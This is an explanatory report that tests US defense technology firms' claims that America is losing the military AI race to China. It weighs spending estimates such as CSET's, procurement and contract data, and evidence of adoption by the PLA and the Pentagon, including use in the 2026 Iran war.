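# The claim by US defense technology firms that America is losing the military AI race to China

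## What the firms say about China, and what "losing" means

Since about 2023, leaders of American defense technology firms have warned that the United States could lose its military lead because China is putting artificial intelligence (AI) to military use faster. These firms are newer than contractors such as Lockheed Martin, usually venture-funded, and sell software or autonomous weapons to the military. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, Palmer Luckey, founder of Anduril, and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI and ran it until 2025, have been prominent in making this case. All three want the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) to make more use of products from companies like theirs, and soon. They differ considerably on how far China has come, and each has described the danger more strongly at some times than at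 others.

The firms sell different things. Palantir, founded in 2003, makes software for armies, intelligence agencies and companies. Its Maven Smart System is a decision support system, software that combines data and suggests targets, plans or priorities to commanders. Anduril makes anti-drone defenses, pilotless aircraft, and surface and undersea vessels, along with Lattice, a program that connects them. Luckey, talking to the Hoover Institution (2026) in May, called Anduril a "product company" because it develops weapons with its own money and then offers them to the government. As Wang described it to Congress on July 18, 2023, Scale AI labels and prepares the data that AI systems learn from, builds tools for testing those systems, and sells a platform called Donovan that helps officials make sense of incoming information (House Armed Services Committee, *Man and Machine*, 2024).

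The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces, including its navy, air force and rocket force. The PLA uses the word "intelligentization" for the stage of modernization in which AI and autonomous systems become central to how it fights. The word describes an ambition, which a military can hold for years with few results. A military can fund research, publish a request for proposal (a public notice of what it wants to buy) and even take delivery of a system that no unit then uses. Adoption is narrower and means that military units use AI regularly.

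Military AI includes autonomous systems, which are drones, vehicles or vessels that can carry out part of their task without a human steering them. Anduril's pilotless fighter jet, the Fury, is one example. Military AI also includes decision support software and more routine uses. At the hearing where Wang spoke, Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, mentioned defending networks against intruders and predicting injuries among soldiers. A country could be well ahead in one of these areas while far behind in another.

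### The argument

At full strength, the firms' argument has four steps:

1. AI will decide future wars.
2. The PLA is adopting AI faster than the Pentagon.
3. The causes lie at home: the Pentagon buys slowly, and many of Silicon Valley's best engineers would rather not work for it.
4. The government should therefore buy commercial AI, and quickly.

The forecast about future wars relies on a comparison with the atomic bomb. In an excerpt from their book that The Free Press ran in February 2025, Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, write that aircraft carriers and fighter jets will become accessories to software, and that drone swarms will soon find and kill an enemy at a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons. They also see one difference between AI and the bomb, according to a summary of the book by Shortform, a publisher of book guides. Parity was enough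 to keep the peace in the Cold War because neither side could start a nuclear war and survive it, but they expect AI to give the decisive advantage to whoever builds the most sophisticated systems first.

Much of the urgency depends on that difference between AI and nuclear weapons. If rough parity in AI deterred war as rough parity in warheads did, a narrowing American lead would be unwelcome but survivable, whereas if a small edge would decide a war, even a close second place is dangerous. No two great powers armed with advanced AI have fought a war, so the forecast that a small edge would be decisive remains untested.

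Luckey complains that much defense work runs on cost-plus contracts, under which the government covers a contractor's costs and adds a percentage as profit. A company that finds a way to make a $6 million item for $3 million therefore cuts its own income. Others without Luckey's stake also see a problem with procurement. C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023) reported that the July 2023 panel counted it among several major obstacles. Existing law provides some basis for the proposed remedy. According to Shortform's account of the book, a 1994 statute tells federal agencies to buy commercial products whenever possible, and Palantir sued the Army in 2016 for failing to consider its software. A federal judge ruled that the Army had to find out whether commercial options existed.

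Luckey calls Silicon Valley's reluctance a "national divorce" between the technology industry and national security. Karp and Zamiska give three examples. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used software to analyze reconnaissance imagery, and Google stepped back from it. In 2019, Microsoft employees objected to supplying headsets to soldiers. OpenAI barred military uses of its models when it released ChatGPT in 2022. This evidence was already dated when the book came out. By the book's own account, Microsoft went ahead with the headsets, and OpenAI changed its policy in early 2024.

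All of this concerns the American side. The claim about the pace of PLA adoption needs separate evidence, because both militaries could be slow. The speakers know the Pentagon from years of selling to it, but the direct experience of China that they cite is mostly with its industry. Luckey used to have virtual-reality headsets made there by the million, and Wang toured the country as an investor about four years before testifying.

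### What each speaker has said

In July 2023, Karp wrote in the New York Times that an AI arms race was under way whether Americans liked it or not and that the technology industry should embrace its links with the military (Fortune, 2023). Karp and Zamiska make the case at book length in *The Technological Republic* (2025). Its preface and first chapter deal with American history and with engineers who build photo-sharing apps, and give no evidence about the PLA. The Free Press excerpt's only figure on military AI spending is for the United States, where the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about a fifth of one percent of its proposed budget. The excerpt has nothing on rivals beyond the assertion that they will develop battlefield software whether or not the United States does.

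According to Shortform's summary, the book's evidence on China concerns facial recognition and drone swarms, and Karp and Zamiska believe China and other authoritarian rivals are racing ahead in both fields because those countries have a unity of purpose that America lacks. Neither example offers much support for the claim about adoption. The Chinese facial recognition that Wang described to Congress was used for domestic surveillance, and progress with swarms does not show how many PLA units fly them.

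Karp and Zamiska don't write as though America has already lost, either. Their preface urges engineers to preserve an "enduring yet fragile geopolitical advantage" that the United States and its allies "have retained". Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025) reads the book as a warning that China now has its best opening in decades to challenge America's standing, which implies that China has not yet overtaken the United States.

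Karp made his best-known remark on the subject on June 5, 2025, when he told CNBC that AI was dangerous and that "either we win or China will win", as reprinted in Newsio's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous* (2025). OODA Loop's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous* records that he also said in the interview that the United States had an advantage at the time. The remarks are compatible, since the first is about who will eventually win rather than who was ahead that day. By November 2025 he was arguing that the country must "absorb a lot of risk" to win, according to Axios' *U.S. must "absorb a lot of risk" in AI race* (2025).

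In April 2026 Palantir condensed the book into a 22-point manifesto on the social network X. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, gives its main points on defense: the atomic age is ending, AI will be the basis of the next era of deterrence, and America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" over whether to build AI weapons. The last point concerns what rivals intend, not how much they have built. The London Review of Books reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, believes the United States is already at war with China and that the big traditional contractors are holding its military back. A country can be at war without being behind, so this too is little evidence of relative progress in AI.

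Luckey's most alarming statement is a scenario from a 2025 TED talk, in which China attacks, American fighter jets "are shot down one by one and Taiwan falls within weeks". In 2026 the Hoover interviewer read him the line and asked why the United States, with its larger budget, was not stronger than China. Luckey barely mentioned AI and talked mostly about factories and focus. He said China gets perhaps ten times as much for its money, so a development program that costs $1 million in America might cost $50,000 to $100,000 there. He attributed this to automation and excellent engineers, and called the idea of cheap Chinese labor outdated. He said American companies now draw up designs and leave Chinese engineers to work out how to make them.

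He added that the PLA has a simpler job because it is building one force for one purpose, to invade and occupy Taiwan, while the United States prepares to fight on two or more fronts anywhere in the world. If he is right, China would keep part of its advantage even if the Pentagon reformed how it buys software.

Luckey has been slightly more hopeful about AI itself. He told The Axios Show in March 2026 that the American lead over China is "extremely small". Daily Caller News Foundation's *Palmer Luckey Warns US Lead Over China In AI Is ‘Extremely Small’* gives his reasons as China's success in duplicating American models and its undemocratic government. Two months later he told the Hoover Institution that America was "way ahead" on original invention and that it was "not even close". Both remarks can be true if China copies American inventions within months, which would leave America with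 a large lead in ideas and a small one in products. Luckey seems to see it this way. He described patents as instruction manuals for China and wanted many more of them kept secret, because he thought even a one-year delay would be worthwhile. In July 2026 he also said that Chinese students are learning AI while American colleges lag, according to *Anduril’s billionaire founder warns U.S. colleges are falling behind China* (Fore, 2026).

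Wang's 2023 testimony comes closest to a claim about adoption. He told the subcommittee that the country that works new technology into its fighting forces fastest and best "wins". As evidence, he cited a speech by Xi Jinping, the more than 79 large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that China had launched since 2020, and PLA investment in drone swarms, adaptive radar and autonomous vehicles. He also said that China was spending about three times as much on AI as the US government. This evidence concerns inputs and intentions rather than adoption, since a military can invest in drone swarms for years before any brigade trains with one.

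His remedies had more to do with use. He said the Pentagon produces over 22 terabytes of data a day and wastes most of it. It had started no new flagship AI project in the six years since Project Maven. Wang also wanted more investment, better testing and a trained workforce, and presented the plan as a way to "maintain" America's edge. Defense One (2023) likewise summed up the day's testimony as a warning that the Pentagon must act quickly or lose an advantage it still had.

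Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, testified alongside Wang and was more optimistic. He said that a year earlier he would have given the United States the advantage in algorithms and China the advantage in data, with hardware too close to call. Large language models and limits on China's access to advanced chips, he said, might now be shifting the advantage back toward America. Wang left Scale AI for Meta in June 2025, and his testimony describes both militaries as they were more than three years ago.

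Investors' views on the PLA are harder to determine. The subcommittee printed Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in the same hearing record, but the essay is about AI in general rather than China's armed forces.

### Already behind, narrowly ahead, or heading for defeat

These statements amount to three claims of very different strength. The strongest is that the United States is already behind. A more modest claim is that it still leads but the lead is small or shrinking. The weakest is that the United States will lose unless it changes course, whatever its position today. This last claim is also the hardest to refute, because it fits both a country that reforms and stays ahead and one that fails to reform and falls behind. It would be undercut only if the Pentagon didn't reform and the United States kept its lead anyway.

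"Ahead" can also refer to at least four things:

- The best AI models. Commercial laboratories build these, so a country can lead here even if its armed forces use none of them.
- Money spent on military AI. Spending shows effort, and if Luckey is right about Chinese costs, a dollar of it buys very different amounts in the two countries.
- AI systems in use by military units. This is adoption, and it is what the argument's claim about the PLA's pace refers to.
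- The capacity to build drones and ships in quantity. Factories, shipyards and raw materials matter more here than software does.

| Speaker and date | Statement | Strength of the claim | What "ahead" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, July 2023 (House Armed Services Committee) | China spends about three times as much on AI | Already behind | Money |
| Wang, July 2023 (House Armed Services Committee) | The fastest to integrate new technology wins | Will lose unless it changes | Systems in use |
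| Karp and Zamiska, 2025 (Shortform) | Rivals are racing ahead in drone swarms | Already behind, or close to it | Unclear: development or use |
| Karp, June 2025 (OODA Loop) | One side will win; America has a leg up | Will lose unless it changes | AI in general |
| Luckey, 2025 (Hoover Institution) | Taiwan falls within weeks | Will lose unless it changes | Mostly capacity to build |
| Luckey, March 2026 (Daily Caller News Foundation) | The lead is "extremely small" | Small lead | Models |
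| Palantir, April 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | Adversaries will not pause | Will lose unless it changes | AI weapons in general |
| Luckey, May 2026 (Hoover Institution) | China gets ten times as much for its money | Already behind | Capacity to build |

Most of the statements on record fall short of the strongest claim, that the PLA leads in working military AI. When Wang and Luckey describe America as behind, they are talking about budgets or factories. The passage on drone swarms comes closest to the strongest claim, but it does not distinguish a swarm in a laboratory from one in a combat unit. Some of the statements about a lead are also less precise than they sound. "Extremely small" describes the size of a gap at one moment and does not show whether the gap is shrinking.

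The firms also mean different things by "losing." In Luckey's scenario, the United States loses a war over one island. Wang told Congress that the country risked ceding global influence, technological leadership and democracy itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Karp as saying that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. The United States could suffer one of these losses without the others. For example, it could still deter an invasion of Taiwan if its AI models were only second-best, and having the best models would not keep it from running out of missiles.

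The remedy, buying commercial AI faster, would most directly affect the systems that American units use. It would do much less for shipbuilding. Luckey wants a navy of a thousand ships or more, many of them with small crews or none. Asked what the fleet should look like in three years, he said little could change in that time. He thought useful results would take about five years and the more interesting ones about ten.

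## Whether China spends more on military AI

Spending is the only measure of who is ahead for which the firms have offered exact figures. In his July 2023 testimony, Wang put the PLA's spending on AI in 2020 at $1.6 to $2.7 billion and the Pentagon's at $0.8 to $1.3 billion. Because China's defense budget is much smaller, he concluded that the PLA was spending ten times as large a share of its budget on AI. Defense One reported that he put the shares at one to two percent for the PLA and 0.1 to 0.2 percent for the Pentagon. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had cited nearly the same ratio before any witness spoke, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript.

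Wang's source was *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The study is careful, but its estimate of PLA spending is much rougher than Wang's use of it suggests.

### From 343 contracts to $1.6 billion

The researchers gathered 66,207 procurement notices that PLA units and state-owned arms companies published between late March and the start of December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements that a supplier had won an equipment contract. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "unmanned", "algorithm" and "intelligent", and found 523 matches. They discarded 180 with no clear connection to AI. The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the publicly announced equipment contracts.

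They then applied that percentage to an estimate of China's equipment spending. China last published a detailed breakdown of its defense spending for 2017, when equipment took 41 percent. If the share was the same in 2021, equipment took about $86 billion of the official $209 billion budget, and 1.9 percent of that is $1.6 billion.

The last step is the weakest, because it treats AI's share of contracts as its share of spending. That is accurate only if AI contracts are worth about as much, on average, as the others. The 18,354 contracts cover everything from toilet seats to finished combat drones, and the study gives no average price for those unrelated to AI.

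The AI contracts that the researchers found were small. The 205 with available prices totaled about $49 million over eight months. (A note in the study also gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which must be a slip for about 350 million.) They averaged $240,000 and ranged from $1,300 for an "intelligent" alarm to $3 million for a system to manage drone data. If the contracts without prices were similar, all 343 would total roughly $80 million, or $120 million over a full year. More than nine-tenths of the $1.6 billion is therefore an estimate of spending that the researchers could not see.

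The inference has some basis, because Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA's largest programs are probably classified or otherwise missing from their data, and they describe $1.6 billion as a rough minimum. But an estimate this indirect can't support a ratio as definite as "ten times".

The $2.7 billion at the top of Wang's range comes from an earlier CSET study that used different documents and a different method. That study estimated that China spent at most this much on defense-related AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". The range therefore runs from a minimum for equipment purchases to a maximum for research two years earlier. Fedasiuk and colleagues had already combined the two numbers to argue that the PLA's annual AI spending was in the low billions of dollars.

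### The American spending that Wang left out

Fedasiuk and colleagues put the Pentagon's AI spending in 2020 at $0.8 to $1.3 billion, with a further $1.7 to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Wang's comparison used only the first range.

The omission matters because the Chinese count includes such systems. Of the 343 contracts, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, and the researchers counted ordinary off-the-shelf drones as AI-related. They note that most analyses of the US budget treat autonomy as separate from AI, while their keywords for the PLA covered both.

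Including the second range raises the American total to between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion, which is probably more than the PLA spent. It also changes the comparison by share of budget. China's official budget was $209 billion in 2021, and the study's figures imply an American budget of about $715 billion. The table uses these budgets for several versions of the comparison.

| What the comparison counts | PLA | Pentagon | PLA's share of budget, relative to the Pentagon's |
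|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's figures | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | 4.2 to 11.5 times |
| US unmanned and autonomous systems added | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | 1.1 to 3.7 times |
| Vehicle contracts removed from the Chinese floor | about $1.0 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | 2.7 to 4.4 times |

Even on Wang's own figures, ten times is near the top of the possible range. When the figures for both countries include drones and other autonomous systems, the gap shrinks to between almost nothing and a little under four times. Dividing by the smaller budget that China announced for 2020 would raise that range slightly, to between about 1.3 and 4 times.

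Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the PLA's AI spending was "likely on par" with the US military's, and CSET's summary called the two "roughly equivalent". Wang's testimony gave Congress a very different impression of the same research. He was probably right that the PLA gives AI a higher priority, if it spends about as much on AI as the US military does from a budget less than a third the size. But the amount of money a military spends on AI, rather than the share of its budget, limits how many systems it can develop and buy.

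### Why the Chinese figure could be too low

The PLA may well spend more on AI than CSET estimated. Nearly a quarter of the notices in the collection were confidential or secret, and the researchers expected the most expensive AI projects to be among them. The Pentagon has secret programs too, but it publishes far more about its budget than the PLA does.

The $1.6 billion also covers only equipment purchases, while the American figures include research. A fairer Chinese total would add the two ends of Wang's range, since one is for purchases and the other for research. If research spending was at its ceiling of $2.7 billion, the total would be $4.3 billion, and the share of the PLA's budget spent on military AI would be about 3 to 6 times the Pentagon's, with autonomous systems included on both sides.

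The choice of buyers also affects the result. State-owned companies, military academies and research institutes awarded most of the 18,354 contracts. The PLA's five service branches awarded only 3,726, of which 188, or 5 percent, were related to AI. Since the branches buy the equipment that troops use in operations, 5 percent is arguably the better proportion to apply to the $86 billion. That would give $4.3 billion for purchases alone. Adding the research ceiling would bring the total to about $7 billion, which would make Wang's tenfold ratio nearly right if the Pentagon's spending was at the bottom of its range. The PLA could have spent that much, but only if every uncertain assumption is settled in favor of a higher figure.

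Prices are also lower in China. Fedasiuk and colleagues write in a note that the yuan has more than four times the purchasing power of the dollar. They appear to have misread the OECD data they cite, which show that a little over four yuan buy in China what one dollar buys in America. A dollar exchanged for about seven yuan at the time, so a dollar's worth of yuan bought about 1.7 times as much in China as a dollar did in America. Multiplying the PLA's $1.6 to $2.7 billion by 1.7 gives $2.7 to $4.6 billion, almost the same as the Pentagon's $2.5 to $4.8 billion. The adjustment is crude, because general price levels are a poor guide to the cost of radar or military software. It also doesn't support the tenfold claim, since lower prices raise the purchasing power of the PLA's whole budget along with the AI part of it.

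### The $14.75 billion comparison

Wang's other claim about money was the threefold gap in AI spending. In July he referred only to spending by "China", but in December he wrote in his *Written Statement* (2023) for a Senate forum on AI and national security that China's "government" was on track to spend $14.75 billion, compared with $5.5 billion in President Biden's budget request for 2024.

The Chinese number is a forecast of the size of China's whole AI market, not of government spending. Wang's source was CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), a short item from the Chinese state broadcaster about the forecast, which was made by IDC, a market research firm. IDC's announcement of an earlier edition, *China's Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (IDC, 2022), describes the measure as total investment in information technology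 for AI and discusses the growing number of businesses taking part. The total would include a Chinese bank's purchase of software to detect fraud.

The American number covers much less. Wang took it from a list of AI funding at federal agencies, which the law firm Pillsbury published in its review of the 2024 budget request. The list includes more than $1 billion for the Department of Health and Human Services and $24.5 million for a data system at the Department of Homeland Security. Wang was comparing everything Chinese companies and public bodies would spend on AI with what the US government had requested for its agencies.

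A like-for-like comparison would probably show the United States ahead of China. IDC put China at about 10 percent of the world market in 2023 and expected it to rank second among countries in 2026, presumably behind the United States. Neither number in Wang's comparison measures military spending, so the comparison has no bearing on whether the PLA is outspending the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon's request for 2027

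All these figures are old, and the Pentagon's plans have changed a lot since. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, it requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. That is about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in 2026. The group tests drones and the software that coordinates them, and it took over Replicator, a Biden-era program for acquiring thousands of cheap drones.

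The $54.6 billion is nearly two-thirds of what CSET's researchers estimated the entire PLA spent on equipment in 2021. Much of the $54.6 billion would pay for aircraft, boats and other hardware rather than AI, but the same was true of many of the Chinese contracts.

Congress may never approve most of this money. Only $1 billion of the request was in the Pentagon's regular budget. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 percent, depended on a separate budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion for defense from that bill. Jules Hurst, its acting comptroller, said reconciliation money was more flexible and suited fast-changing technology. Breaking Defense called the plan a gamble even when the Pentagon presented it, because Democrats had a good chance of winning a chamber of Congress in November.

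After Democrats did well in the midterms, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that the reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought the money in any smaller bill would have to go toward the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said in late November that Congress had run out of time for reconciliation, as Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026).

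That leaves the regular spending bills, which offer far less:

- The House Appropriations Committee approved its version by 34 votes to 27 on June 24, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert's FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee summary lists $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group.
- Senate appropriators released theirs in November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes an additional $3 billion for the group's work, spread across the military services.

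If the Senate's $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the total would be $4 billion, which is about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted but nearly 18 times the group's 2026 funding. The House figure would be more than four times the 2026 funding.

The senators objected more to the method of funding than to the drones. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argue that "one-time infusions of cash" can't produce steady progress. They point out that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. This complicates the firms' claim that the Pentagon is reluctant to buy. The department requested an extraordinary sum for autonomous systems, and the main obstacles were the funding method it chose and the vote count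 in Congress.

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by late November. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that month that the Pentagon was operating under a continuing resolution, a law that temporarily extends existing funding. The organization that would use autonomous weapons is also unsettled. On December 2, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described early steps toward a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before.

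Comparing the 2027 request with CSET's $1.6 billion would repeat Wang's mistake in the opposite direction. The Chinese figure is based on contracts from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and it counts actual purchases, while the Pentagon's figure is only a request. China's official defense budget was growing by more than 6 percent a year when CSET made its estimate. At 6 percent, $1.6 billion in 2021 would become about $2.3 billion by 2027. But the PLA's AI spending may not have grown at the same rate as the overall budget, and it could have risen as abruptly as the Pentagon now hopes to raise its own.

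## Which military has put more AI to use

No public study has directly measured whether the PLA is adopting AI faster than the Pentagon. In the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) warned that it is hard to establish where either military stands, "let alone conduct a direct comparison between the two".

The evidence varies a lot in strength. A request for proposals shows what a military wants, and a contract shows that a supplier has agreed to provide it. A demonstration shows that a system worked at least once, in conditions its organizers chose. Evidence of regular use comes mainly from wars, exercises and the figures a military publishes about itself. The United States has recently used AI in a war and publishes some figures on its use. China is more secretive and has had no such war, so most evidence about the PLA consists of requests, contracts and demonstrations.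 The comparison may therefore make the Pentagon's use of AI look greater, relative to the PLA's, than it is.

News reports often blur the difference between requesting AI and using it. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an article about a report by two House committees, the PLA is "actively using" the Chinese language models DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training. But the procurement records it cites show only that the PLA requested servers able to run those models.

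### What the PLA asks for and buys

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select these from a larger collection, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting. The PLA asked for AI in every domain of war. It wanted software to recognize submarines from sonar, track satellites, predict unrest from news and social media, and build a searchable library of material for deepfakes. Most requests had small budgets, many set deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers found none for a major weapon.

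This is the best documentary evidence for the claim that China moves quickly. Short deadlines let the PLA try many ideas and drop the failures, and Probasco and colleagues see this as a reason for the Pentagon to reform its own purchasing. But they could not tell whether the requests led to systems that worked or that units adopted. Three months for a software prototype is also not comparable with the years the Pentagon spends on a fighter jet. And many requests excluded companies that had been in business for less than three years.

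Contracts are better evidence because they show purchases. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years. The 2,090 with published prices total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which is barely more than the average for the 2020 contracts in *Harnessed Lightning*. The PLA announced 1,039 awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 percent. (The study's figure of 16 percent doesn't match its own counts.) The total value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent. The public record shows modest growth rather than a sudden rush, but both CSET collections leave out secret contracts, so the PLA almost certainly buys more than they show.

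The suppliers are changing gradually. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them less than 15 years old. China intends this shift under military-civil fusion, its policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities for military technology. Even so, state-owned companies and research institutes with defense ties took eleven of the top fifteen places. At least one newcomer's product is in military use. The PLA Rocket Force has flown the TB-001, a combat drone from a company founded in 2016, on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

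PLA authors are less confident than the requests might suggest. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA ties, published between January 2024 and July 2025. (The lead author is Austin Horng-En Wang of RAND, a research organization, not the founder of Scale AI.) Many of the articles discuss using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The writers complain that real-world data is scarce and poorly integrated, and that commanders understand too little about AI.

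Bresnick had found similar worries in 59 articles from 2020 to 2022, and many of their authors believed the PLA was behind the US military. Complaints about data therefore span at least five years. Researchers who want funding have a reason to dwell on shortcomings, but censorship discourages criticism of the PLA, so the complaints deserve some weight.

Journal articles don't reliably show what a military does in practice, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. As visible results, they cite the Information Support Force, which the PLA created in April 2024 to run its networks, and the unmanned systems shown in a Beijing parade in September 2025. Both are weak evidence that the PLA uses AI day to day.

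Some of the PLA's difficulties would remain even if it received everything it has asked for. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University told Military Times that the PLA lacks the operational data American forces have gathered over decades of war, and that its centralized command conflicts with the decentralized decisions AI-enabled operations need. Chinese leaders hope AI will make up for inexperienced officers, but those officers must still judge the software's recommendations.

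Purges have also reached weapons scientists. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) report in *PLA Watch #18* that three academicians with defense backgrounds disappeared from the roster of the Chinese Academy of Engineering in March 2026. They warn that a broad crackdown could weaken weapons programs.

### What American forces already use

The strongest evidence of adoption by either military comes from the war with Iran, which lasted from February 28 to April 8, 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System to speed up targeting, and US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, cites an intelligence official who said staff once processed fewer than 100 targets a day. According to the official, software that recognizes objects in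 images raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

These figures measure speed, not success. The campaign hit about 340 targets a day, so a shortage of processed targets was probably not the main constraint. Steckler argues that the faster strikes neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights. He also told The Washington Times (2026) that the AI work took place "in a very central location", whereas in a war with China scattered units might have to use such tools while the PLA jammed their communications. Still, the US military regularly used AI in a war, and there is no comparable public evidence for the PLA.

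Maven has spread well beyond that war. Several branches of the US military have made it their mandatory reporting system, according to The Washington Times, and NATO contracted for it in March 2025. Maven is a Palantir product, so its spread weakens the claim that the Pentagon is reluctant to adopt commercial AI.

Office use has grown too. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* reports that the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, which gives its workforce commercial AI, starting with Google's Gemini. By June 2026, three million people had access to language models on Pentagon networks and more than one million had used them, according to Scharre (2026), executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Someone who logged in once presumably counts as a user, so these numbers don't show how many people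 use the models regularly. Scharre wants the Pentagon to track monthly users and how much they use the models.

The Pentagon's annual report on the PLA, also from December 2025, is fairly cautious about Chinese adoption. According to DefenseScoop, officials wrote that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with American ones and that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate recent private sector AI breakthroughs into military systems". This wording does not show that the PLA has done so.

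Scharre nevertheless believes the American advantage is fading. In a June essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he argues that the United States no longer has "a discernible advantage in emerging technologies". Iran, a much weaker country, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. He expects that within months China's armed forces will have models as capable as those the US military used against Iran. He writes that adopting a tool first matters more to a military than inventing it first, but his evidence on China concerns models, chips and drone manufacturing rather than what PLA units use. His essay therefore supports the claim that the American lead is shrinking, but doesn't show that the PLA has overtaken the US military in using AI.

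Military Times misread an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point when it reported that the US armed forces have a "commanding" AI lead. In the article, Captain Kyle Dotterrer applied that word to the whole country's data centers and investment. The United States has more than 4,000 data centers and China roughly 400. Dotterrer points out that data centers are of little help to a ship or forward base that has lost its connection, and he thinks China's institutions are better designed for moving inventions into military use.

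### How far slow buying explains American delays

Steckler lists eight barriers to adoption in the US military, and slow purchasing falls under only one of them, bureaucracy. The others are technical limits, military culture, politics, weak industry, testing requirements, the difficulty of making systems work together, and oversight.

Several of these obstacles held back Replicator, which had delivered only hundreds of the planned thousands of drones by its August 2025 deadline. Two officials told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason. The services insisted on using their existing contracts, and two offices managed the purchase of one drone model, the Switchblade. Faster contracting alone would not have solved two other problems. A committee had chosen the Switchblade for most of the order, although it cost roughly $100,000 and had struggled in Ukraine, and American industry had little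 capacity to build drones in bulk.

Buying a system doesn't guarantee that troops will use it, either. Starting in 2014, the Army spent hundreds of millions of dollars pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Units began deploying without the drones, and one commander explained that better aircraft were available. The Army still kept the program until 2025. Steckler, whose squadron took part, blames a culture that rewards persistence and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure.

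The Pentagon can buy quickly when it wants to. In summer 2025, SpektreWorks, which has perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone it reverse engineered from Iran's Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. The Pentagon can adopt software even faster. A Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

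Defense Secretary Hegseth signed an AI strategy on January 9, 2026 that aims to make such speed normal. It requires the department to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release. It also creates a monthly "barrier removal board" to waive internal rules, and gives officials who refuse a request for data seven days to justify the refusal. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* summarizes the strategy's position as being that moving too slowly is now a greater risk than moving imperfectly.

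The strategy reflects much of the firms' diagnosis. Its attention to data is overdue. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI program said the data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabeled. But rules about purchasing and data alone can't change military culture or build drone factories. In March, Scharre (2026) welcomed the focus on speed but listed cultures "that resist uncomfortable change" among the real obstacles. Steckler adds that cutting back on testing could slow adoption, since soldiers may avoid tools they don't trust.

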